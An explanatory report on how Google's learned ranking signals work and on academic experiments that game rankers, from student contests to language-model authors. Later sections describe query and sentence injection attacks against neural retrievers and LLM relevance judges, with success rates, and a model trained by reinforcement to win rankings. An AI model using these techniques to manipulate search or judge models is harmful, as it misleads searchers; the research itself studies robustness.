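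RankBrain computes a page's relevance score from the text of the query and the page. Word vectors help it generalize. If the training data shows that a page suits one query, the page will also score well when a word in that query is replaced with a synonym, because the two queries have similar vectors. In the example, the vector for "prescription" is probably close to the one for "medicine", so the friend passage would be penalized less for its choice of words.

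RankBrain takes a lot of computing power, so Google used it to adjust the initial scores of only the top 20 or 30 results. But in a 2015 interview reported by 9to5Google, Google research scientist Greg Corrado said that RankBrain interpreted a "very large fraction" of queries and had become the third most important ranking signal. A year later, Google's Jeff Dean said it was "involved in every query" and changed the rankings in "a lot of queries", according to Search Engine Roundtable. Neither man gave a percentage. Nayak testified that RankBrain improved search quality more than any other single launch he could remember.

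RankBrain treats a text as a bag of words and ignores their order, so it cannot distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". This matters for the pharmacy query, which depends on the link between "medicine" and "for someone". Even with RankBrain, Google still returned pages about filling prescriptions until a later system, DeepRank, changed this.

### BERT and the reranker

Google's researchers addressed word order in 2017 with the transformer, a neural-network component that recalculates each word's vector from the words around it. Part of the calculation, called attention, determines how much each neighbouring word contributes. In Nayak's example, "the animal didn't cross the road because it was tired", the vector for "it" moves close to the one for "animal". If the sentence ends "because it was too wide", the vector moves towards "road". BERT, which Google published in 2018, stacks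 as many as 24 transformer layers.

BERT first learns to predict words hidden in ordinary text, which requires no human grades. Engineers can then train it further on a narrower task, such as putting pairs of passages in the right order.

The usual way to rank with BERT is to build a reranker, which takes the query and one passage joined into a single sequence. The vector for "someone" in the query can then depend on "friend or relative" in the passage, and the last layer's output becomes one score. A well-trained reranker might give the friend passage 2.1 and the counter passage 0.3. Because the whole network has to run for each pair of query and passage, and can't run until the query arrives, search engines use rerankers only on a short list of candidates.

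DeepRank is Google's name for BERT when Google uses it for ranking. Google has published little about DeepRank's design, but it probably works in a similar way. Nayak testified that it was the largest single improvement to search since RankBrain. With DeepRank, the pharmacy query returned a US health department page about whether a friend or relative can collect a prescription.

Google wrote in *Understanding searches better than ever before* (2019) that BERT would help it better understand one in ten English-language searches in the United States. For one example, "2019 brazil traveler to usa need a visa", Google had been returning pages for Americans going to Brazil. By about 2021, according to Google, BERT played a critical role in "almost every English query". The two figures may measure different things, since a model can take part in ranking a query without improving the results.

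Google also acknowledged in its announcement that BERT failed on the query "what state is south of Nebraska", where its best guess was a community called South Nebraska. That answer matches the query's words but not its meaning, which is the kind of mistake people expect from a word-matching formula.

### RankEmbed and the dense retriever

A reranker can only choose among pages that an earlier step has found. If that step requires pages to contain the query's words, a good page that uses different words may never reach the reranker. A dense retriever avoids this by representing each whole query and passage as a vector. Google's dense retriever is RankEmbed, which Google later rebuilt around BERT.

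RankEmbed is a dual encoder, which means that it converts the query and the page into vectors separately. It then compares them with a dot product, found by multiplying the vectors' matching numbers and adding up the results. Take vectors of only two numbers, with (0.6, 0.8) for the pharmacy query, (0.8, 0.6) for the friend passage and (1, 0) for the counter passage:

$$\text{friend: } 0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.96 \qquad \text{counter: } 0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0 = 0.60$$

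All three vectors have length 1, so the passage closer to the query has the larger product. Training can use the pairwise loss again to move the vectors of good matches together and those of bad matches apart.

An engine can compute the passage vectors in advance and store them. When a query arrives, the engine computes only the query's vector and looks for stored vectors nearby. This is much faster than running a reranker on every page. But the model has to compress each passage into one list of numbers before the query arrives, so it can lose a detail that a reranker would have caught.

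Nayak's accounts of RankEmbed's strengths do not quite agree. In 2023 he testified that it helped especially with long-tail (rare) queries. Notes from his January 2025 call say that it did well on common queries but could perform poorly on rare ones. These could both be true if results for rare queries were very poor before RankEmbed improved them.

RankEmbed also gives authors another way to get a page into the results. Most candidates still come from the traditional index, which lists the pages containing each word, but RankEmbed adds "a few more", as Nayak agreed under cross-examination in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023). Those extra pages need not contain the query's words, so an author's page could become a candidate by satisfying the learned model instead.

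### A language model with a prompt

At the far end of the scale, an engineer writes an instruction in plain English, such as "Grade from 0 to 3 how well this passage answers this query", and gives it to a large language model along with the query and passage. The model might return 3 for the friend passage and 1 for the counter passage. The model needs no special training on ranking. Anyone can read the instruction, but the grade depends on billions of parameters learned from general text.

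| Signal | What people decide | What data determines |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 with tuned constants | The formula | Two constants |
| Fitted sigmoid | The input and the type of curve | The midpoint and steepness |
| Navboost | What to count and how to divide it | Every entry in the table |
| LambdaMART | The list of features | How the features combine |
| RankBrain, DeepRank, RankEmbed | The network's design and training goal | The features and how they combine |
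| Prompted language model | The instruction | How the model applies the instruction |

Large models are usually too slow to run on every search, but a model can evidently shape rankings without scoring any pages at search time. MUM, a Google language model from 2021, has a thousand times as many parameters as BERT. Nayak testified that it was too big and slow to run for every query, so Google used it to train smaller models and ran those instead. Google still states in its guide to ranking systems that it does not use MUM for general ranking, but Nayak also testified that MUM had led to very significant improvements in RankEmbed.

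### How Google mixes the two

In his February 2025 call, Kim said that the vast majority of signals are hand-crafted and named only RankBrain and DeepRank as exceptions. He described three fundamental signals: anchors (links from other pages), body (the words on the page) and clicks (historically, how long a searcher stayed on a page before returning to the results). Google combines at least these three into a score for how well the page's topic fits the query, in what the notes describe as a "relatively hand-crafted way".

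Kim was describing the number of signals, not their importance. RankBrain was one of hundreds of signals in 2015 but already the third most important. The list of exceptions also seems incomplete because it omits RankEmbed, which the notes of Nayak's call describe as one of Google's main signals trained with language models.

Nayak's account, from a call two and a half weeks before Kim's, is more mixed. Google found that it could break DeepRank's output into parts that resembled its traditional signals, and that combining these "predicted" signals with the traditional ones produced better results. In the example, the friend passage's single score of 2.1 might become 1.5 for its topic and 0.6 for how useful searchers would find it. Kim thought the purpose was to make the signals more transparent, though he said he did not know the details. Engineers can compare such parts with the signals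 they know, but a neural network still produces each part.

Nayak also said that Google avoids simply predicting clicks, because they are easy to manipulate and a poor proxy for a good experience. Google still uses clicks, however. Navboost counts them, and Google trains RankBrain, DeepRank and RankEmbed partly on them, then adjusts all three using raters' grades. Anyone who could fake enough clicks might therefore influence a learned signal through its training data, but would also have to affect the raters' grades to control it fully.

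Both calls warrant some caution because Google arranged them as part of its defence. Its lawyers took part, as did James Allan, the computer scientist who testified for the company about what data it should have to share with competitors. Google had reason to present its signals as the product of long, careful engineering that rivals could easily copy. This argument mattered because the court declined to make Google share signals that were mainly the result of engineering and innovation.

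Google explained in a 2019 presentation, the year before the lawsuit, that it had not turned ranking over entirely to deep learning because deep learning was "still a black box". It also said that DeepRank had not replaced RankBrain and that the two had complementary strengths. The company's policy was the same in 2023, when a lawyer read this out, but Nayak said the two systems were becoming less complementary as DeepRank took on more of RankBrain's work.

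By January 2025, Google was rethinking its search system "from the ground-up", with language models in a larger role. The results so far are most visible in the answers. In November 2026, Google launched its Gemini 4 Hydrogen model worldwide in AI Mode, its conversational form of search (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search gets major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen*). But older signals still affect which pages such a model receives. New Google documentation describes a customized Gemini working alongside the traditional ranking and quality systems (Petrarca, 2026, *Google's New Documentation Reveals How AI Search Selects and Ranks Web Pages*).

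Speed is one reason to keep the stages. According to Search Engine Land, Dean said in early 2026 that a search system built on language models would not be very different from existing ones, because it would first identify some 30,000 documents and then narrow them to perhaps 117 that deserve real attention. *Google DeepMind Develops New AI Search Ranking Model* (Montti, 2026) describes a DeepMind model intended to rank documents without the limitations of current systems, but a research model is weak evidence about what runs in the live engine.

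Bing may rely more on learned signals. Kim said Microsoft builds very complex machine-learning systems, and Nayak agreed that Google had heard Microsoft used a lot of machine learning. Both were describing a competitor, and Nayak has never worked at Microsoft.

Neither company's search results isolate the effect of one kind of signal. If a page stuffed with "medicine" ranks poorly on Google, DeepRank may have scored it badly, but the cause could also be BM25's limit on repetition, a lack of clicks in Navboost or a low quality score. A gamed page that ranks well is just as hard to interpret, because a hand-crafted signal may have raised its position even though a learned signal correctly scored it low.

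## What resisting gaming means and how rankers compare when people compete

In a laboratory, researchers can run one ranker at a time, give people a reason to game it and record what happens. Outsiders cannot do this with a live commercial engine. Several groups have run such experiments with open models and short texts. They first had to decide what to measure, because "hard to game" has at least four meanings, and a ranker can do well on one and badly on another.

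### Four kinds of resistance

Suppose the writer of the counter passage, which explains how to hand in a prescription, wants it to outrank the friend passage, which answers the pharmacy query. One measure of resistance to gaming is the size of the smallest edit that would achieve this. If adding a single word is enough, the ranking is unstable.

Another measure is how much money, time or how many failed attempts it takes to gain rank. This can differ greatly from the size of the change. One link from a university is a tiny change to the web but hard to get, while fifty extra copies of a word are a large change to a page but take no effort to add.

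Searchers care more about how far irrelevant pages can rise than about the order of relevant ones. If two pharmacists' pages both answer a question, they could swap places every day without leaving searchers worse off. But if an irrelevant page from a shop selling cold remedies reaches the top, the ranker has failed, even if the owner spent a year getting it there.

Finally, an exploit does less damage if engineers close it quickly. A readable formula should help them do so, as Kim argued, but it doesn't guarantee a quick repair. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina described link farms for hire in 2005, and Google announced Penguin in 2012, though it may have made quieter repairs in between. Engineers can retrain a learned ranker on examples of a trick without understanding why it works, but retraining may also change the scores of pages that never used the trick.

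Most experiments measure stability, because software can compute it without anyone reading the pages. Stability is a poor measure on its own. If an engine ignored the text of pages and sorted them by the date its crawler first found them, its ranking would be perfectly stable, because no edit could move a page, but it would also be useless. An old page about cold remedies would always rank above the friend passage. Any ranker that responds to content has to move pages when their content changes. If the author of the counter passage adds a sentence that answers the question, the page should rise, but a stability measure would count this against the ranker.

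### How small a change moves a score

Goren, Kurland and colleagues (2018), in *Ranking Robustness Under Adversarial Document Manipulations*, worked out the mathematics of stability for rankers that use a list of features, as LambdaMART does. They write the feature values of a page for a given query as a vector $d$, and an author's edit as a vector $v$ added to it. The size of the edit, $\|v\|$, is the length of that vector. The simplest case is a linear ranker, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

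$$f(d) = w \cdot d + b$$

RankSVM, which learns its weights from pairs of better and worse pages, is a common example.

Their first definition, pointwise robustness, is the size of the smallest edit that raises a page's score:

$$\rho_{point} = \min \|v\| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(d+v) > f(d)$$

For every linear ranker, this is arbitrarily close to zero. The proof takes one step. Choose a feature with a positive weight $w_i$ and raise it by a small amount $\varepsilon$. The score goes up by $w_i\varepsilon$, which is greater than zero however small $\varepsilon$ is. (If all the weights are negative, lower a feature instead.)

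This matters less in practice because authors add whole words, so they can't make arbitrarily small edits, and a page with a slightly higher score may keep the same rank. Rankers built from decision trees look better on this definition. A tree that tests whether a page's BM25 score is above 9 gives the same answer at 7.0 and at 8.9, so many small edits have no effect. But a page at 8.99 needs only a tiny edit to cross the threshold, and then its ranking score jumps.

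Pairwise robustness is closer to what authors care about. If page $d_1$ ranks above page $d_2$, it is the size of the smallest edit that reverses them:

$$\rho_{pair} = \min \|v\| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(d_2+v) > f(d_1)$$

Goren and colleagues prove that with a linear ranker, the edit a lower page needs to overtake the leader is at most slightly larger than the distance between the two pages. Its author can match the leader's feature values, then slightly increase a feature with a positive weight. People in ranking contests also tend to copy the leader.

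Both definitions look for the author's best possible edit. To compare rankers on the same edit, the researchers use a bound on how far the score can move:

$$|f(d+v) - f(d)| \le \|w\|\,\|v\|$$

For a linear ranker, the left side is $|w \cdot v|$, which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. With two features weighted 3 and 4, $\|w\|$ is 5, so an edit of size 0.1 moves the score by at most 0.5. An author gets the full 0.5 by raising the first feature by 0.06 and the second by 0.08, in proportion to their weights.

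Engineers can tighten this bound with regularization, which adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss so that the model fits less of the noise in its training data. A stronger penalty makes $\|w\|$ smaller. Goren and colleagues conclude that, other things being equal, more heavily regularized linear rankers produce more stable rankings.

The "other things being equal" matters a lot because halving every weight halves the bound but also halves the gap between every pair of pages, so the order is exactly as easy to change. Regularization helps RankSVM because the ranker is trained to put a gap of at least 1 between the better and the worse page of each pair. To close a gap of 1, an author has to make an edit of at least $1/\|w\|$, which is 0.2 when $\|w\|$ is 5 and 0.5 when it is 2. If training can keep the gaps while shrinking the weights, authors need larger edits to change the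 order. If the penalty is too strong, the gaps shrink as well, and the ranker becomes more like the useless engine that ignores content.

Regularization also lowers a model's variance, which is how much the model would differ if engineers had trained it on another sample of data. Goren and colleagues conjecture that for any learned ranker, linear or not, lower variance means more robust rankings. If they are right, a large neural network could well be easier to move than BM25, which has only two constants to fit. They couldn't prove this in general, so they looked for evidence in pages that people had rewritten to gain rank. (Some later researchers have aimed for certified robustness, a proof that no edit within a stated size can lift a page into the top results.)

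### The student contests

The pages came from a contest that Nimrod Raifer and colleagues had run among 52 students on an information retrieval course. Five or six students competed on each of 31 queries, all with a clear commercial purpose, for eight rounds. The students received the query and an example of a relevant document, then wrote up to 150 words of plain text. A higher rank earned them bonus points towards their grade. From the second round on, they could read everyone's previous entry and see its rank, but nobody told them how the ranker worked. The contest produced 1,279 documents, 897 of them unique.

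The ranker was LambdaMART, using features computed from the text. Five annotators also labelled each document as valid, keyword-stuffed or spam, and the organisers demoted any document that at least four annotators had not labelled valid. They also penalised students for copying each other or staying too close to the example. Crude stuffing therefore didn't work, whatever score LambdaMART gave it, so the contest is a better test of subtle rewriting than of blatant spam.

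Goren and colleagues ranked these documents again with their own versions of RankSVM and LambdaMART, then compared each round's order with the next. They measured the share of document pairs that swapped places, known as the Kendall tau distance, and how often the top document changed. If five documents go from the order ABCDE to BACDE, one pair in ten has swapped and the top document has changed. Shuffling five documents at random would swap half of the pairs on average and change the top document 80% of the time.

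With LambdaMART, 34% of pairs swapped between rounds and the leader changed 60% of the time. RankSVM was steadier, at 26% and 40%. The extra stability didn't reduce relevance here. RankSVM was slightly better at putting relevant documents first, although that difference could be chance.

The researchers also varied the regularization of each ranker. Across 71 versions of RankSVM, the correlation between $\|w\|$ and the share of swapped pairs was 0.89. For LambdaMART, the correlation between the number of trees and leaves and the share of swapped pairs was 0.67. Both results fit the conjecture, but the RankSVM result depends partly on which versions are included. The researchers excluded those with $\|w\|$ of 15 or more because they had sampled part of that range too heavily. Including them lowers the correlation to 0.81, and the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values, drops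 to 0.33.

On ClueWeb, a large web collection with far more irrelevant pages, the RankSVM models' rankings improved as $\|w\|$ rose to about 5 and got worse after that. It seems that a moderate penalty is good for both relevance and stability, but that beyond some point an engineer has to choose between them.

### Hand-crafted formulas against neural rankers

In *Are Neural Ranking Models Robust?* (2021), Wu, Zhang and colleagues ran eleven rankers on the same student documents. BM25 and query likelihood, which estimates how probable the query's words would be in text like the page's, were hand-crafted. Three others learned to combine features that engineers had listed. The remaining six were neural, including BERT used as a reranker and ColBERT, which uses BERT to compute word vectors for the query and the page separately, then compares them. The table ranks all eleven by stability (how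 rarely the leader changed) and by relevance (how well they put relevant documents first).

| Ranker | Kind | Stability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Hand-crafted | 1st | 2nd (tied) |
| Query likelihood | Hand-crafted | 2nd | 2nd (tied) |
| DRMM | Neural | 3rd | 11th |
| RankSVM | Learned from listed features | 4th | 1st |
| ColBERT | Neural, based on BERT | 5th | 9th |
| Conv-KNRM | Neural | 6th | 10th |
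| BERT | Neural | 7th (tied) | 7th |
| Duet | Neural | 7th (tied) | 8th |
| DSSM | Neural | 9th | 5th |
| PRank | Learned from listed features | 10th | 4th |
| LambdaMART | Learned from listed features | 11th | 6th |

The two hand-crafted formulas were the most stable rankers, and only RankSVM beat them on relevance. The other rankers don't divide neatly into hand-crafted and learned. The least stable, LambdaMART, works on features that engineers chose, while BERT, which works on the text itself, came in the middle. Stability also doesn't guarantee relevance, since DRMM was the third most stable ranker and the worst at finding relevant documents.

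The contest was also poorly suited to detecting harm, because 1,113 of its 1,279 documents (87%) were relevant. If the relevant documents were spread evenly over the queries, about three-quarters of all pairs would consist of two relevant documents, and swapping those does searchers little harm. Wu and colleagues suggest that BM25 and query likelihood are the least sensitive to differences between relevant documents. A ranker that could distinguish an excellent answer from an adequate one might reorder documents more and serve searchers better. Neither stability measure shows whether the new leader was better or worse than the old one.

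Another likely explanation for LambdaMART's last place is that the students were trying to game a LambdaMART ranker, not BM25. They had spent eight rounds finding out what raised their rank under LambdaMART, and they presumably kept the edits that worked. The AltaVista test of TrustRank had the same problem, because the spammers in that index had been targeting other formulas.

This doesn't explain why BM25 was more stable than BERT, since nobody was trying to beat BERT either. If anything, edits aimed at a ranker built on text features should have disturbed BM25 more. The gap is therefore evidence that this version of BERT was easier to disturb. But Wu and colleagues trained their neural rankers for this test on only 150 ClueWeb queries at most. On MS MARCO, a collection with hundreds of thousands of training queries, ColBERT ranked clearly better than BM25, and BERT slightly better. A search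 company would use far more than 150 queries, and if the variance conjecture holds, more data should make its models more stable.

Wu and colleagues also ran a "query attack", in which software misspelled a word in each query. Searchers make typos by accident, and a page's author has no control over them, so this test measures resistance to noise, not gaming. Changing one character cut BERT's ranking quality by 28%, BM25's by 23% and LambdaMART's by only 13%. LambdaMART was one of the more robust rankers here, although it was the least stable on the student documents. DSSM lost less than 1%, but its ranking quality was already so low that BERT with the typo still ranked much better than DSSM without it. The paper's overall conclusion, that neural rankers are less robust in most cases, also draws on tests with unfamiliar kinds of query and document, so it is not a conclusion about gaming.

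### When language models write the pages

More recent contests have used neural rankers. In one, students competed on 15 queries for seven rounds under E5, a dense retriever. In *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models*, Bardas, Mordo and colleagues (2025) took a recorded round of this contest, had GPT-4o rewrite one student's document, and ranked it against the documents the other students had submitted in the next round. They did the same with a round of the older LambdaMART contest. They gave GPT-4o earlier rankings as hints and told it to stay close to the original text.

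The measure of success was scaled promotion, the number of places gained divided by the largest move possible from that position. Going from fourth to second among five documents scores 2/3. Negative values mean a fall. With the two best prompts, GPT-4o scored 0.35 and 0.32 under LambdaMART, and 0.24 and 0.34 under E5. The students it competed with averaged about −0.1 in every case.

So the same author did about equally well against a ranker with hand-crafted features and against a dense retriever. The comparison is only rough, because the two contests had different queries and different numbers of rivals. The researchers also picked these two prompts out of 192 because they did well on both datasets, so their scores look better than a typical author's would.

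Bardas and colleagues then ran a live contest ranked by E5, in which the students could respond to GPT-4o's pages but didn't know a machine had written them. The model's gains shrank to 0.10 and 0.05, but it stayed ahead of the students. Annotators judged 80% of its documents relevant, compared with about 65% of the students'. Much of the model's optimization was therefore legitimate, and a ranker that rewarded it was working as intended.

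Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025), in *CSP*, replaced all the human competitors with five instances of Llama 3.1, a small open model. The instances competed on 30 queries for 30 rounds, and the researchers repeated the contest under E5, BM25 and Contriever, another dense retriever. The choice of ranker made almost no difference to how the instances behaved. They copied the winners and converged on similar pages under every ranker. Using a different language model to write the pages had a much larger effect.

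Three people also judged whether the top-ranked documents in the E5 and BM25 contests were relevant. In most rounds, an average of more than 1.9 of the three called a document relevant, with either ranker. This is some of the most direct evidence on harm, and it favours neither ranker. But each copy of Llama started from a supplied document and was told to stay close to it, so it had little opportunity to write something irrelevant.

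### A model trained to win

The language models writing documents in those contests were guided by prompts. In *RLRF* (reinforcement learning from ranker feedback), Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) trained a model to win. Copies of a small Mistral model competed with each other on 450 queries, with E5 ranking their documents. For each query, the researchers took the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked documents from one round and trained the model to be more likely to write the first and less likely to write the second. The loss is a version of the pairwise loss used to train rankers, with E5's ordering in place of a human rater's. The model never received E5's scores or any details of how E5 works.

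The researchers then entered the trained model in contests on 50 new queries against four untrained models of different kinds. By chance, each competitor would win 20% of rounds. The trained Mistral won 60%, and its best rival won 11%, although the untrained Mistral had been the weakest of the four models. When the researchers trained it only on its own rewrites, without competitors, it won just 29%. So much of its advantage seems to have come from learning to beat rivals, in addition to learning what E5 rewards. Gemma and Qwen models trained in the same way won only about a third of their rounds, and a trained Llama did no better than its best opponent.

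Human annotators rated the relevance of documents from the first and last rounds on a scale that stops at 3. In round 1, the trained Mistral's documents averaged 2.73 and an untrained rival's averaged 1.83, so E5 was right to rank the trained model higher. By round 30 the rival had nearly caught up, at 2.77 to 2.80, yet the trained model still won 66% of the games in that round and the rival won 6%. Authors had adapted to E5 by then, and it was rewarding something that the annotators did not count as relevance. The harm to searchers was small, since nearly all these pages were relevant, and the rating scale may hide real differences between good pages.

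The model's training also helped it when BM25 did the ranking. The version trained on E5 won 29% of rounds under BM25, against 21% for its best rival. A version trained on Contriever won 58% under BM25, more than the 50% it won under E5. Perhaps it had learned to use more of the query's words, which would help with both kinds of ranker. The researchers didn't train a model against BM25, so we can't tell which ranker is easier to beat for a model trained against it.

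An author with a bigger model may not need to train it. In a separate test on recorded student documents, the trained Mistral, with 8 billion parameters, had a scaled promotion of 0.27. An untrained Gemma with 27 billion parameters scored 0.30 and stayed much closer to the original text. Size alone didn't guarantee promotion, since documents from an untrained Qwen with 32 billion parameters fell in the rankings.

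### The closest thing to equal effort

A fair comparison would give authors the same budget against each kind of ranker and then have people judge the pages that rise. None of these contests does both. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2025) comes closest to equalizing effort. It tested five automated authors, which edited documents from earlier student contests, against each of six rankers: two word-counting formulas, two dense retrievers and two language models prompted to judge relevance.

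The word-matching author replaces one sentence on a page with one from a rival's page that contains more of the query's words or whose vocabulary is closer to that of the top pages. Two others make the same swap but choose the sentence by its vector, one using Contriever and the other E5. The last two, Gemma and Llama, rewrite the page freely. The researchers tuned each author's settings for each ranker. The table shows the scaled promotion, with the students' own edits for comparison.

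| Author | BM25 | TF-IDF | Contriever | E5 | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Word-matching | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Contriever-guided | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| E5-guided | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Gemma | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Llama | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

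Every automated author gained rank under every ranker. Averaged over the five authors, the rankers had similar scores, from 0.23 for Llama to 0.29 for Contriever. They differed more when the author matched the ranker. The best result was 0.43 against the word-counting formulas, 0.33 and 0.36 against the dense retrievers, and 0.50 and 0.64 against the language models. Llama was the hardest ranker to game on average, but the easiest for an author that also used Llama.

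The rows for the word-matching and vector-guided authors come closest to comparing equal effort, because each of these authors changes a single sentence. In those rows, the dense retrievers resisted gaming somewhat better than BM25. But the vector-guided authors had to follow a stricter rule, which might account for the whole difference. They could use a new sentence only if another model found a strong enough logical link between it and the one it replaced, while the word-matching author only had to keep some overlap in wording.

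The language models' high scores are harder to compare with the rest because Gemma and Llama could rewrite a whole page. But in practice, a full rewrite takes an author little more effort than adding one sentence, and learning which model a search engine uses could be very valuable. An author who can't find out might train a surrogate model, a copy of the hidden ranker built from its observed rankings, and test edits on it.

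Nachimovsky and colleagues did not have people judge whether the promoted pages were still relevant, so their table is much better evidence of how hard it was to gain rank than of the harm done. All of these contests used short texts without links or click data. The ranker stayed the same while the authors adapted to it, so the contests provide no evidence on how quickly engineers could repair either kind of ranker.

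## Whether matching by meaning made keyword stuffing obsolete

In 2018 John Mueller, who advises site owners for Google, called the practice "boring keyword stuffing". He said search engines had plenty of experience with it because it had been popular in the 1990s, according to Search Engine Roundtable. He later added that it is usually easy for them to ignore. Mueller was crediting practice, not language models. A stronger claim is that matching by meaning made stuffing pointless, and the argument for it has three steps:

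1. A semantic model can match a page that contains none of the query's words.
2. The exact words therefore carry no special advantage.
3. Repeating them is therefore useless.

The evidence for the first step is good. In *ABNIRML* (2020), MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues compared pairs of passages that contained each query word equally often but differed in how relevant human assessors found them. A ranker scored +1 if it rated the more relevant passage clearly higher, −1 if it rated the other clearly higher, and 0 if the gap was too small to matter. BM25 averaged −0.03, as expected when the word counts are equal. A BERT reranker averaged +0.34, and one built on T5, another Google language model, averaged +0.41. Word matching alone also misses a lot. In *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026), BM25 put a correct passage first for only 22.7% of the human-written questions in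 the QASPER collection.

But a model that accepts synonyms may still give the original words a higher score. In the two-number example of a dense retriever, the pharmacy query had the vector (0.6, 0.8), and the friend passage, which answers it, scored 0.96. If the model encodes pages and queries in the same way, a page that contains only the query, "can you get medicine for someone pharmacy", also gets the vector (0.6, 0.8). Its score is $0.6^2 + 0.8^2 = 1$, so it ranks above the passage that answers the query.

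MacAvaney and colleagues found a similar preference in rerankers, which don't compare two separate vectors. When they replaced relevant passages with the bare text of the query, BERT scored the query higher almost every time (+0.96), and T5 did so less consistently (+0.27). They also compared passages with the same relevance grade but different numbers of query words. BM25 usually scored the passage with more query words higher (+0.88), and BERT (+0.41) and T5 (+0.40) also tended to, though less consistently. However, these were ordinary passages that nobody had written to fool a ranker.

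### Putting the query into unrelated text

*Illusions of Relevance* (Tamber and Lin, 2025) tested text that somebody might plant on purpose. It used the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO and queries from the 2019 and 2020 editions of TREC, an evaluation programme run by the US standards institute. It tested five dense retrievers, four rerankers and two LLM relevance judges, which are large language models prompted to grade a passage from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant).

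In query injection, the attacker inserts the text of a query into a passage that does not answer it. For each query, the researchers used five random passages and five "scrambled" ones made of random words. In sentence injection, the attacker adds an unrelated sentence to a passage that does answer the query. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the altered passage ranked first or, for the two judges, received a grade of 3. All insertions are at the start of the passage.

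| Model | Random passage, query once | Random passage, query three times | Scrambled words, query three times | Relevant passage, one unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dense retrievers* | | | | |
| BGE-base | 0.4 | 17.5 | 43.5 | 2.5 |
| BGE-large | 0.0 | 12.0 | 38.6 | 8.7 |
| E5, fine-tuned | 0.0 | 20.4 | 22.7 | 9.9 |
| E5, not fine-tuned | 6.8 | 14.6 | 47.8 | 3.5 |
| Arctic | 0.6 | 16.3 | 30.5 | 8.9 |
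| *Rerankers* | | | | |
| MiniLM | 13.0 | 24.7 | 20.2 | 0.4 |
| MonoT5-base | 7.6 | 29.3 | 32.8 | 0.4 |
| MonoT5-large | 4.5 | 27.2 | 39.0 | 0.0 |
| RankT5 | 1.9 | 15.7 | 23.3 | 7.2 |
| *LLM judges* | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 22.6 |

Repeating the query in a passage helped it rank higher with all nine retrievers and rerankers. With BGE-base, a random passage ranked first in 0.4% of attempts with one copy of the query, 9.3% with two and 17.5% with three. Reaching the top five was easier than ranking first, and a passage with three copies did so in 42.9% of attempts with BGE-base and 61.2% with MonoT5-base.

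The full query worked better than its main words alone. Three copies of the main words, without common ones such as "how" or "do", put a random passage first in 6.6% of attempts with BGE-base, less than half the rate for the full query. Position also mattered, since a single copy at the start of a random passage put it first in 7.6% of attempts with MonoT5-base, but a copy at the end never did.

Scrambled words worked better than real passages against eight of the nine models. This is surprising because these models respond to word order and a reader would reject gibberish at once. Tamber and Lin suggest that a scrambled passage has no coherent subject to compete with the query, so the query dominates the score. A separate spam filter would likely flag the scrambled text, but this experiment didn't include one.

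The results also varied with the kind of query. On SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, adding one copy of the query to a random passage put that passage first in 85.2% of attempts with MonoT5-large, compared with 4.5% on the TREC queries. On CLIMATE-FEVER, which consists of claims about climate change, the figure was 98.9%. A passage that repeats a claim also asserts it, so a model might score the passage as if it were evidence. That can't be the whole explanation, because adding the query also succeeded in 74.6% of attempts on a collection of finance questions.

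The comparison put rerankers at a disadvantage, because a planted passage had to outrank only about 100 candidates with a reranker but millions with a retriever. An attacker on a live engine would first have to get the passage onto that short list.

### The missing BM25 baseline

The main results don't include BM25 as a target, so they show that neural models are vulnerable to query injection, but not that they are more vulnerable than hand-crafted formulas.

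The BM25 formula gives a rough idea of what the missing row would contain. An average MS MARCO passage has 58 words. Three copies of a seven-word query bring it to 79. With $k_1 = 1.2$ and $b = 0.75$, each query word then scores

$$\frac{3 \times 2.2}{3 + 1.2\,(0.25 + 0.75 \times 79/58)} \approx 1.46$$

times its IDF. In a genuine answer of average length, a word scores 1 if it appears once and 1.38 if it appears twice. The stuffed passage would therefore beat an answer that used every word of the query twice. Some answers would still win by being short or by using the rarest word many times, but BM25 would probably fall for this trick more often than any of the nine neural models did.

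The difference is probably larger for a single copy. Under BM25, one copy of the query scores about 0.95 per word, almost as much as a genuine answer that uses each word once. With the dense retrievers, one copy put a random passage first in 0% to 6.8% of attempts. If this estimate is about right, semantic matching removed most of the benefit of mentioning a query once on an unrelated page, but less of the benefit of repeating it.

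### Putting unrelated text into a good passage

Query injection almost never raised the grades from the two LLM judges, but they did badly on sentence injection. GPT-4o gave a perfect grade to 53.2% of relevant passages that began with an unrelated sentence. Adding a second unrelated sentence raised the figure slightly, to 55.7%, although one would expect more irrelevant text to lower the grade, as it lowered the ranks from the retrievers and rerankers. When there was only one unrelated sentence and it came at the end of the passage, the figure was 30.6%.

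This is a milder mistake than ranking gibberish first, because the passage still answers the query. The judges were told to reserve a grade of 3 for a passage "dedicated to the query" and could give a 2 if the answer was "hidden amongst extraneous information". A 2 was reasonable, so GPT-4o was usually at most one grade too generous. It also gave 97.9% of these passages at least a 2, but that mostly shows it recognised an answer that was there.

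The extra sentence could be an advertisement, a false claim or abuse, and readers would see it because the text around it is good. Honey pot pages used Unix manuals in the same way to attract people to pages with hidden links. When Tamber and Lin inserted sentences from a collection of machine-written hate speech, GPT-4o still gave 41.4% of the passages a perfect grade, compared with 63.1% for ordinary sentences of similar length. An attacker could also generate the surrounding text instead of copying a good passage. When the researchers had GPT-4o write answers of about 200 words and put an unrelated sentence at the start of each, GPT-4o graded every answer a 3.

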